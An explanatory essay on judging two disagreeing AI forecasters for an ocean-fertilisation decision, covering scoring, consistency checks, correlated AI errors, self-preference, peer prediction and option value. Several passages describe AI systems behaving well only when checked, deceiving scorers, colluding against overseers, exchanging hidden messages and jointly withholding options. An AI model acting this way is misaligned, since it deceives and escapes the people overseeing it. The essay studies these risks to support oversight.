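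### How much evidence a record contains

The usual way to score forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average of the squared errors that Tetlock and colleagues used for their long-range forecasts, so lower is better. Suppose the two systems forecast whether three fish stocks will grow next year, and the first two grow:

| | Stock 1 (grew) | Stock 2 (grew) | Stock 3 (shrank) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
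| System A | 90% | 60% | 20% | (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.07 |
| System B | 70% | 70% | 30% | (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.09 |

System A did better, but the ranking depends on one fish stock. If the third stock had also grown, A would have scored 0.27 and B about 0.22.

A fair comparison takes far more than three questions. Suppose A gets 75 percent of yes-or-no questions right in the long run and B gets 70 percent. If each answers its own set of n questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores, which is roughly how far chance typically moves it, is

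√((0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / n) = √(0.3975 / n).

Researchers commonly take a difference seriously only if it is at least two standard errors. For a gap of 5 percentage points, that requires n = 4 × 0.3975 / 0.05², or about 640 resolved questions for each system. Even then, the measured gap would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. An 80 percent chance of reaching that threshold requires about 1,280 questions each. If the official has only 20 past ocean projects to ask each system about, the measured gap would have to be at least about 28 points to reach it.

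The official needs fewer questions if she gives both systems the same ones. If one system is right and the other wrong on only 15 percent of them, about 240 are enough. But this calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If all 240 concern fish stocks in the same unusually warm year, a system that misjudges the heat may get most of them wrong, and she will learn little more than she would from a single question.

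### AI forecasters and the best human forecasters

Several AI forecasters now have long records, and on questions that resolve within months the best of them are about level with the best human forecasters. ForecastBench is a continuing test with some questions generated from data such as share prices and others taken from prediction platforms. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier report by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5,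 which had a Brier score of 0.101.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute estimates statistically how the same people would do on later questions. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and seldom updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has the kind of interest Goldman had in mind, but the objection is sound. *Not So Fast* also suggests that some AI systems may have copied market prices, because GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found none that clearly beat the market price they were given. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters'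 median. So a system could do very well on those questions just by repeating the price.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares AI forecasts with fresh human ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. Chance could easily produce that gap, which is roughly the difference between giving 50 percent and 50.1 percent to what actually happened. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points, roughly the difference between 50 and 61 percent. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time and others came second and fifth, but notes that the human entrants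 are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

So the official can reasonably trust a good AI system's forecast of next season's catch about as much as a superforecaster's, but she has much less reason to trust its forecast for year 80.

### From a few months to eighty years

The Metaculus Cup tests forecasts only about four months ahead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the resolved questions on ForecastBench also have the shortest time horizons. Over a few months, a forecaster can do well by working out how often similar things have happened before and adjusting slightly for the present case. This is harder over eighty years, because ocean conditions may go beyond anything on record and no market quotes a price for the catch in year 80.

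That method has already failed in one fast-changing field. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one. Some experts see these misses as a single mistake that affected many related questions. Others think that reasoning from broad trends works better in this field than reasoning from past frequencies. If a warming ocean is a similar case, the same habits that help a system succeed on ordinary questions could lead to errors about the fisheries.

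Asking more short-term questions might not help. Suppose A and B use the same ocean model except for how fish respond once the water has warmed by two degrees. Until then, the two systems give identical forecasts. The official could score them on 10,000 short-term questions and find no difference, even though the decision depends entirely on how fish respond after that warming.

Unlike most questions in the competitions, hers is also conditional. She wants to know whether the fishery will collapse if she spreads the minerals. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. The experts it consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

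Even an accurate conditional forecast could mislead the official about what the minerals cause. If governments tend to try minerals where the fisheries are already failing, collapses will follow the minerals more often than usual, even if the minerals are harmless. The institute is studying such forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved position in the game, change one decision and compare the results, but the official can't do that with the ocean.

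Astral Codex Ten describes an ideal experiment for testing long-range forecasts, which would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI system and then ask it to forecast them. Forecasting companies already do something similar over shorter periods by giving their systems a snapshot of old data. In principle, the official could restrict A and B to what people knew in 1946 and ask them about the fisheries of 2026. But the restricted systems would not be the ones advising her, and any later knowledge left in them would make them look better at forecasting than they were.

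A system may also perform differently when it predicts that someone will check its answers. Training can reward accuracy only where somebody can score the answer, so a system can learn to be careful on questions of that kind and stay careless or slanted on the rest, without any plan to deceive. A system that aimed to mislead the official would have good reason to be accurate on everything she could check, because a good record would make her more likely to believe it about the ocean. In both cases, the system's record would look the same as that of a system that is equally careful everywhere.

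She can make this harder by not revealing which questions she will check, for example by mixing in questions about field studies whose unpublished results she already knows. This works only if the systems can't tell the test questions from the real ones, but they can easily recognize that nobody will soon score a question about year 80.

### Checking whether the answers fit together

One kind of test needs no outcomes at all. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for answers that can't all be correct. If a system gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the test can't show which. Formally, the tester looks for a relation P between questions that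 guarantees a relation Q between their true answers:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here f(x) is the system's answer to question x. If even one set of questions satisfies P but the system's answers violate Q, the system has made a mistake.

Researchers tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any person. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning, so the rating should stay the same. It usually did, but in about 180 of 200,000 randomly generated positions, the rating changed by more than 0.5. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning and recommended a move. That move allowed White to force checkmate, and once it was played, Leela's estimate fell to zero.

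Stockfish, another superhuman program, also failed some of the tests. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced its failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. When the researchers used an algorithm to find failures instead of picking positions at random, they found up to nine times as many large ones. A program can therefore win almost every game against people and still make an occasional blunder that a beginner could recognize. Such blunders hardly affect its record over thousands of decisions, but one could occur in the single decision the official has to make.

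Fluri and colleagues also tested two language models on questions about the future. They measured each inconsistency on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. The last column gives GPT-4's results when they instructed it to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together.

| What should hold | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite too |
|---|---|---|---|
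| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Sports records and running totals never go backward | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Linked probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A), since each product is the probability that A and B both happen. These models are now old, and GPT-4 was already more consistent than its predecessor. The last column matters more for the official because the instruction nearly eliminated one kind of inconsistency without improving the others. Training a system to pass the known checks may therefore not make its forecasts more coherent in general.

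She can design checks for her own case. Suppose she asks one copy of system B for the chance that the minerals will cause a collapse within 40 years, and another copy for the chance within 80. If the answers are 45 percent and 40 percent, at least one is wrong, because any collapse within 40 years is also a collapse within 80. The copies must not be able to communicate, as with cross-examination in a debate. Other researchers have looked for subtler contradictions by cross-examining a model over several turns, though only on questions with known answers.

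Each question must state which option she adopts, because a forecast can affect her decision, and the outcome depends on that decision. If she asks only whether the fishery will collapse, B may give a low probability because it predicts she will take its advice and reject the minerals. A second copy of B may give a high one because it predicts she will approve them, and both answers could be sound. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't handle such cases.

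A system that passes every check may still be wrong. Suppose System A gives a 2 percent chance of collapse and a 98 percent chance of survival, while B gives 40 and 60. Both pairs add up to 100 percent, and neither rewording the questions nor checking the arithmetic will show which is closer to the truth. A system that answered 50 percent to every yes-or-no question would pass the first two checks in the table without knowing anything about the ocean. Fluri and colleagues hope the checks will also help to catch lies, because they assume it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. That may not hold for a system capable enough to invent a complete false account and answer every question from it.

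Failing a check is more informative than passing one. If B's answers about the fishery keep contradicting one another and A's don't, the official has good reason to give less weight to B's 40 percent, but still no reason to believe A's 2 percent.

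## What agreement and disagreement among several systems reveal

The official can also compare the two systems with each other. Suppose she gives both a long list of yes-or-no questions, and A gets 90 percent right and B gets 80 percent. Suppose too that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Then both are right on 72 percent of the questions (0.9 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 2 percent (0.1 × 0.2). They agree on 74 percent, and 2.7 percent of those agreements (2 in 74) are wrong. They disagree on the other 26 percent, where A is right in 69 percent of cases (18 in 26) and B in the rest.

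If she has nothing else to go on, she does best to follow A every time, whatever B answers, and she will be right 90 percent of the time. B's answer only tells her how confident to be in A on a particular question. A is right 97 percent of the time when the two agree and 69 percent of the time when they don't.

These figures change a great deal if the errors are not independent:

| How the errors are related | Questions on which they agree | Agreements that are wrong | A right when they disagree |
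|---|---|---|---|
| They never err on the same question | 70% | 0% | 67% |
| Independent | 74% | 2.7% | 69% |
| B errs whenever A does | 90% | 11.1% | 100% |

In the last row, B's agreement is a reason to trust A slightly less. A is wrong on 10 percent of all questions but on 11 percent of those where B agrees, because B agrees with all of A's mistakes. This also means that A is always right when B disagrees.

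That helps the official, whose systems disagree, only if she knows which is more accurate on questions like hers. If A is really 70 percent accurate on the ocean and B is still 80 percent accurate, then with independent errors A is right in only 37 percent of their disagreements. She can't tell from their records on short-term questions which system is more accurate there. Agreement matters to her too, because both forecasts rely on many things A and B agree about, such as how fast the water will warm.

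### Larger panels

Someone judging between the two proposals might consult a dozen more AI systems. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority votes, which he applied to juries. If every member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that the theorem describes the majority before anyone has seen the votes. With 14 advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 93.8 percent of the time (if a coin toss settles ties). But if the official sees that they have split 8 to 6, the chance that the majority is right falls to 84.5 percent. For equally accurate, independent advisers, only the margin counts:

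odds that the majority is right = (p / (1 − p))^margin

Here p is each adviser's accuracy, and the formula assumes that yes and no were initially equally likely. Six votes on one side cancel six on the other, which leaves a margin of two and odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1. Two advisers who agreed with each other would have given her the same odds. If all 14 had agreed, the odds would have been more than 140,000 to 1.

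Splits like this are normal even on excellent panels, so an official who takes every split as a sign that the panel has failed will discard good advice. With 20 advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, yet at least two advisers dissent on about 61 percent of questions. Sasahara and colleagues prove that 80 percent accuracy is the threshold below which a large enough panel is at least as likely to show such a split as to have a correct majority. That takes at least 6 advisers if each is 60 percent accurate and at least 14 if each is 70 percent accurate. They also cite research in which a single dissenting AI adviser made people less inclined to conform, while wider disagreement confused them.

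Too little disagreement is also a warning sign. If fourteen independent advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, there should be at least two votes on each side about 95 percent of the time. If they are unanimous or have a single dissenter much more than 5 percent of the time, either the questions are easier than the official thought or the advisers are making the same mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues use the term "dissent deficit" for the shortfall in disagreement that remains after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy.

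### How often AI systems err together

AI systems do make the same mistakes, and often. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each question, the answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using a formula from survey statistics:

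effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err on the same questions. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

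The panel of nine judges reached 72.0 percent accuracy by majority vote, and its best member reached 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent by majority vote. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. The judges all gave the same answer to 319 questions, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them.

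On two similar tests, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison slightly overstates the best judge's advantage, because Kohli needed the correct answers to identify that judge, and a different judge was best on each test. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the real panels and panels of independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

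Some of the answers counted as shared errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. But the panel was also worth only about two votes when it chose the better of two answers, which is closer to what the official has to do.

Asking one system the same question many times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports how strongly repeated votes by the same model were correlated on a test in which models choose between answers. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. On that test, predictions of a panel's accuracy were off by a median of 7.8 points when they assumed independent votes and 0.8 points when they allowed for the correlation. Panels that mixed models from different developers also did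 worse than independence would predict.

If A and B had the average correlation that Kohli found, about 8 percent of their agreements would be wrong instead of 2.7 percent, and A would be right in about 80 percent of their disagreements. The official can measure the correlation by testing both systems on questions whose answers she knows. On 200 questions, she should expect both systems to be wrong about 4 times if their errors are independent, 13 times at Kohli's average, and 20 times if B errs whenever A does. Measuring the correlation takes far fewer questions than finding out which of two closely matched systems is more accurate. The test won't reveal a mistake that the systems share only on questions about warm oceans.

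She can make the answers more independent by varying the evidence than by adding models. One system could estimate the danger using only laboratory tests of the metal, and another using the history of other fisheries, with neither seeing the other's work. If they agree, they have reached the same conclusion from different evidence.

### Whether systems favor their own work

The official could ask a third system to choose between the two proposals, or ask A to compare its plan with one from the government's own scientists. This would be unwise if systems prefer their own writing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) describes several earlier experiments that reported such a preference, including one by Panickssery and colleagues on summaries of news articles.

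Even a model that doesn't favor its own work might choose it over something better, because it can't see what is wrong with its answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes such a flaw from tests on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A model that misses such a flaw while doing the work will probably miss it when judging the work, and it might miss the same flaw in someone else's.

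Roytburg and colleagues found a way to distinguish self-preference from ordinary mistakes. They took cases in which a judge had to choose between a good answer and its own worse one, replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model, and had the judge choose again. A judge that picks the other model's bad answer just as often is making ordinary mistakes. When the researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, about half of the results that had shown self-preference were no longer statistically significant.

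The rest did not go away, and in one family of models self-preference grew with size. These are the results for Qwen2.5 models on a test of general helpfulness:

| Size of judge (parameters) | Chose its own worse answer | How much more often than another model's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |

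The larger judges made fewer mistakes in their own favor, but a much larger share of their remaining mistakes came from real favoritism. These models are old and small by current standards, so we can't be very confident that the trend applies to A and B. Still, it gives the official a reason not to assume that a more capable judge will be more impartial.

AI evaluators seem to be influenced less by the name on a proposal than by how it is written. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), researchers had four AI evaluators score plans for defending computer networks and swapped the names of the models that had written them. Over 108 comparisons, putting the evaluator's own name on a plan changed its score by zero on average. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models favor text written by models in general and show no detectable extra preference for their own. That would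 explain why models in a hiring experiment, *AI self preferencing in algorithmic hiring* (2025), favored AI-written résumés over human-written ones from equally qualified applicants. Models may also favor text from related models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of image captions, Qwen-based judges favored one another's captions in 9 of 12 pairings.

The danger for the official is therefore greatest when an AI judge compares A's plan with the scientists' plan. Before the comparison, she can have someone rewrite both plans in the same plain style. In the hiring study, simple measures aimed at the models' ability to recognize their own writing cut the models' bias by more than half. When the choice is between A and B, the third system, which judges them, should come from a developer that made neither.

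### Scoring answers by how well they predict others

In *peer prediction*, a weak judge predicts one system's answer, reads another system's answer, and then predicts the first again, instead of saying which answer is better. If the second prediction is more accurate, the system whose answer the judge read earns a higher score, so nobody needs to know the truth to score the systems. Economists developed the method to get honest reviews and ratings from people, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models.

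In their version, several systems answer the same question, and a small model does the predicting. The procedure goes through every pairing of a *source*, the system whose answer earns the score, and a *target*, the system whose answer the small model tries to predict. For each pairing, the source earns

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

where P is the probability that the small model gives to what the target actually wrote. A source's total is the sum over all targets. The small model can earn a score as well, for honest probabilities.

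Suppose the question is whether the metal will stay near the surface, and yes and no seem equally likely at first. Each system is right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, and the small model's predictions take this into account. Two honest systems then give the same answer 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). So when A says yes, the small model raises its probability that B will say yes from 50 to 68 percent. A earns ln(0.68/0.50), or 0.31, if B says yes, and ln(0.32/0.50), or −0.45, if B says no.

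If A is honest, its average score is 0.68 × 0.31 − 0.32 × 0.45, or about 0.07. If A always reports the opposite of its honest answer, B will match it only 32 percent of the time, and A's average falls to about −0.21. If A gives an evasive answer that gives the small model no information, it scores zero. Of these three strategies, honesty has the highest average score, provided that B is honest.

Copying the majority is not always the best way to score well. A system that understands a hard problem can often explain where others will go wrong, which helps the small model predict their mistakes, whereas a system that doesn't understand the problem can't help the small model predict a correct answer. This works only when the systems write out their reasoning instead of just answering yes or no.

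The theorem behind the method applies when all the systems and the small model start with the same probabilities for each combination of answers. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no system can raise its average score by being the only one to change, and no other equilibrium gives any system a higher average. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the more truthful of two systems will get the higher score. If the small model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule, A's answer improves its prediction of B's exactly as much as B's improves its prediction of A's. With only two systems, the scores are then always equal, so the official should bring in at least a third.

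### What a very small judge achieved

Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. A model with 135 million parameters, about 60 times smaller, produced the scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

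In separate tests, the researchers measured how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. Peer prediction still worked well when the systems were more than 100 times as large as the small model, and it improved as the size gap widened. Direct judging did worse than random guessing once the deceptive systems were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Qiu and colleagues compare the small model to a juror listening to an informant. A juror who could have solved the case alone barely needs the informant, but one who couldn't depends on what the informant says, so an honest informant helps a great deal and a dishonest one does obvious harm.

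This result might have arisen because honest systems tend to resemble one another and so give similar answers. To check, the researchers tested models from different families, as well as groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and the pattern held. It also held for a model that had become deceptive through ordinary training on people's ratings, without being told to lie.

For a single decision, the method is much less reliable than these averages suggest. When a 0.36-billion-parameter model scored honest and deceptive copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the honest copy scored higher on 78.5 percent of questions. That fell to 44.3 percent, worse than chance, when a 3-billion-parameter model did the scoring, and rose to 74.1 percent with a 7-billion-parameter model. The official would have to test several small models on questions with known answers before choosing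 one.

Peer prediction also works better in some subjects than in others. Across the topics within each field, the correlation between average scores and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, near zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction might therefore help judge claims about how the metal affects plankton but fail on claims about how fishing towns will cope with a bad decade.

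### When the systems share too little or too much

A and B may not start with the same beliefs, as the theorem requires. They accept the same measurements and still forecast different futures, so they may well interpret the same evidence differently. Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem for this case. If the systems and the models that predict them come from the same varied population, a large enough number of each makes honesty nearly the best strategy. With n systems and m predictors, it is sufficient that

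m, n ≥ (16(I + L) / ε) × log((I + L)/ε + a/δ)

Here I limits how much one answer can reveal about another, L limits how far members of the population can differ in the probabilities they assign, and a is the number of possible answers. A system could gain at most ε by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For a yes-or-no question with I + L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 5 percent, the bound is 626 systems and 626 predictors. Even then, the possible gain from lying is larger than the 0.07 that an honest system earned in the example. The official has only two systems. Fewer than 626 may be enough in practice, since the experiments used only a handful, but then she is relying on the experiments rather than the proof.

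Shared errors cause the opposite problem. Suppose every system learned from the same mistaken survey that the metal sinks below the depth where young fish feed. Each honestly repeats this, each answer helps to predict the others, and all of them score well. If only one system discovered the mistake, it could lose points for saying so, unless it also explained to the small model why the others would get it wrong. Peer prediction rewards systems for reporting what they believe, so it can't correct a mistaken belief that they all hold.

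It also fails if the systems coordinate, because the theorem rules out only what a system could gain by lying alone. In the example above, if A and B both report the opposite of what they believe, their answers still match 68 percent of the time, and each earns the same 0.07 as before. If they agree to always say yes, and the small model's predictions still assume honest answers, each earns 0.31 every time, more than four times the reward for honesty.

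Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four copies of Llama in which one, two or three had instructions to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter model as predictor, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but deceivers scored better when they made up half the group or more. With a much smaller predictor, each copy tended to score higher by being honest, even when most of the others were lying. However, when three of the four were deceptive, direct comparisons between honest and deceptive copies gave mixed results. The deceptive copies all followed the same instruction to lie but had not worked out a joint plan against the small model. Such a plan could be a harder test.

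### Questions that never resolve

If the official leaves the water alone, her question about the minerals will never get an answer. *Reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasts in such cases. Two separate groups of forecasters consider the same question, and each group's members try to predict the other group's median forecast. If someone says 12 percent and the other group's median is 15 percent, the penalty under the squared-error rule is 0.03², or 0.0009.

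The idea is that careful people who can't communicate will expect one another to look for the truth, because it is the most obvious thing they have in common. Someone who thinks the risk of collapse is about 15 percent, and assumes the other group has the same evidence and ability, should expect that group's median estimate to be near 15 percent too. The official could run several isolated copies of A as one group and several of B as the other, and penalize each copy for how far its estimate is from the other group's median.

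Reciprocal scoring discourages forecasters from reporting what only they know. Suppose B has discovered that heat weakens the fish and puts the risk at 40 percent, but expects A's group to have missed this and forecast 5 percent. B would face an expected penalty of 0.35², or about 0.12, for an honest forecast and none for forecasting 5 percent. B therefore scores best by hiding the discovery that the official most needs to hear. Peer prediction can reward a better-informed system for explaining others' mistakes, but reciprocal scoring rewards only the number it forecasts.

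The groups could also settle on the same convenient figure, such as 50 percent or the estimate in a well-known report. The official has already let A and B read each other's forecasts of the collapse, so each could now get a perfect score by repeating the other's number. She would have to use the method on new questions, such as how much of the metal will reach the seabed, and collect the answers before either system sees the other's.

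### Systems that cooperate against the judge

All these methods work better if each system has its own interests. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* that sufficiently capable systems would probably join forces. They compare the arrangement to a city of sociopaths ruled by a few children. The children might stay in charge for a while by playing the factions against one another and paying informers from a chest of treasure, but this stops working once the sociopaths can take the chest for themselves.

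Yudkowsky and Soares think adding more AIs mostly makes it harder to see where a plan will fail. An AI monitor must be clever enough to recognize every trick of the systems it watches, but one that clever may also betray the people relying on it. They expect the pressure to collude to be strongest when people use AIs to help align a superintelligence, because success would end those AIs' chances of taking power. They also note that models trained separately can already send each other hidden messages.

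The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that collusion among AI systems is not inevitable and that people can make it difficult. To collude, the systems need a common aim, a way to coordinate, and confidence that none of them will report the plan, since a single report can be enough to stop it. Developers can work against all three conditions by using systems with different training and different tasks, limiting communication between them, clearing their memories between tasks, and rewarding some for finding faults in the others' work.

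How much safety this adds, like the value of a vote, depends on whether the systems decide independently. Suppose 20 systems review the ocean plan and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 90 percent. Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers but were worth only about two votes, which suggests that using systems from different companies doesn't guarantee much independence. However, Kohli measured shared mistakes, and systems that misread the same sentences might still report each other.

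A self-interested system will expose a plot only if the reward for doing so, r, is greater than q × s, where q is the plot's probability of success and s is the system's share of the gains. Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with cases where s is control over the world's resources, which is more than any official could offer. Plotters would gain far less from the approval of a bad plan for one stretch of ocean, so Drexler's measures are more likely to work here, unless the systems see the decision as a step toward something larger.

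A and B may be cooperating even though they disagree openly. They could argue for weeks about the metal while neither mentions a third option that would absorb the same carbon without affecting the fishery. She would then be well informed about both plans, but either choice would suit the systems. Before the debate goes further, she can describe only the original problem to a system that has had no contact with either, ask what it would do, and check whether its answer includes anything A and B left out.

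Two systems can't debate while isolated, because each has to answer the other. The judge can still get both independent answers and a debate by collecting the systems' answers separately first and letting them argue afterward. If a new question comes up during the argument, she can ask fresh copies that haven't seen the argument. Even complete isolation won't stop two similar systems from independently settling on the same lie because it is the obvious one to tell.

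The official could also test the systems by giving A a forged message from B that proposes keeping quiet about a flaw in the data. If A reports the message, she learns little, since A may have recognized the forgery. If A goes along with it, she learns that A is willing to deceive her. Yudkowsky and Soares ask what people would do after catching an AI cheating. A developer may have no good answer, because nobody may know how to build a system that doesn't cheat, but the official can at least stop taking A's advice.

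## Deciding when the comparison stays unsettled

The official may finish all these checks and still not know which system is right. She has to choose anyway, and the best choice depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Suppose for simplicity that she doesn't discount later effects and that leaving the water alone scores zero. If system A is right, spreading the minerals gains 100. If system B is right, spreading them brings the same 100 but destroys fish worth 500, for a net loss of 400.

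If p is her confidence that A is right, the plan is worth on average

100p − 400(1 − p) = 500p − 400.

This is positive only when p is above 80 percent. At 70 percent she thinks A is probably right, but adopting the plan has an expected value of −50, so she should hold off. In general, she needs to be at least L / (G + L) confident, where G is the gain if the plan works and L is the net loss if it fails. If the collapse meant a net loss of 9,900, she would need to be 99 percent sure.

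She could also treat a small patch of ocean first. Suppose this trial costs 5 and has a 60 percent chance of revealing which system is right. At 70 percent confidence, her options compare as follows:

| Option | If A is right | If B is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 100 | −400 | −50 |
| Hold off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run the trial first | 55 | −5 | 37 |

There is a 42 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that the trial shows A to be right, in which case she adopts the plan and gains 100. Otherwise she leaves the water alone. The trial therefore yields 42 − 5 = 37 on average. She doesn't need a precise estimate of her confidence, because the trial is the best of the three options whenever her confidence is between about 8 and 98 percent.

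A trial can be worthwhile even if it usually reveals nothing. With only a 10 percent chance of an answer, it would still be worth 2. False reassurance is a bigger danger, because the metal might do no visible harm for forty years. If a quarter of clear results wrongly show the minerals to be safe when B is right, the trial's value falls from 37 to 19. If half do, it falls to 1, and leaving the water alone would be nearly as good.

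### The value of keeping the choice open

Economists call the benefit of postponing an irreversible choice until more is known its *option value*, or sometimes quasi-option value. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to independent work by Claude Henry in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it with a tract of land that someone can develop now or later but can never restore. The owner learns what the land is worth only at the start of the second period. Option value is the difference between choosing after learning this and choosing now on the basis of averages:

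E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

In the ocean case, if the official could learn for certain which system is right, she would have a 70 percent chance of gaining 100 and would otherwise hold off, for an average gain of 70. If she chooses now, the best she can expect is zero. The option value is therefore 70, and a trial that reveals the truth 60 percent of the time is worth 42 before costs.

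The option value is never negative, because someone who receives information can always ignore it. It also doesn't depend on the decision-maker disliking risk, since the calculation uses plain averages. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, replaced uncertain future benefits with their expected value, which leaves out the option value.

Waiting is worthwhile only if it brings information while the choice is still open. In Fisher's model, information arrives as time passes. The official would learn some things by waiting, such as how fast the water warms, but she can't learn what the minerals do by observing untreated water. If she postpones the decision for ten years without running a trial, she may be nearly as uncertain then as she is now.

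A trial can also damage part of what she is trying to protect. Suppose that, if B is right, treating the patch does lasting damage worth 40. That lowers the trial's average value by 0.3 × 40 = 12, to 25. The trial is no longer worthwhile if the lasting damage would exceed about 123, roughly a quarter of the full loss. If the plankton it feeds could spread and cause the whole collapse, the trial is worth −55, the same as adopting the plan immediately and losing another 5.

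Waiting for a trial is less attractive if the minerals do less good when they go in later. At 70 percent confidence this hardly changes the decision, because she wouldn't have adopted the plan now anyway. The trial remains worthwhile until the delay removes 88 of the 100. At 90 percent confidence, adopting now is worth 50 and running the trial first is worth 69, so adopting now is better if the delay reduces the benefit by more than about 20. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes the same tension in climate policy. Money spent on controlling emissions can't be recovered, but warming can't be reversed either, and the damage grows while governments wait.

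There is little evidence about how large option values are in practice. According to the OECD, a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than how the analysts valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over three quarters of the total they would pay. The official shouldn't assume that her case resembles either.

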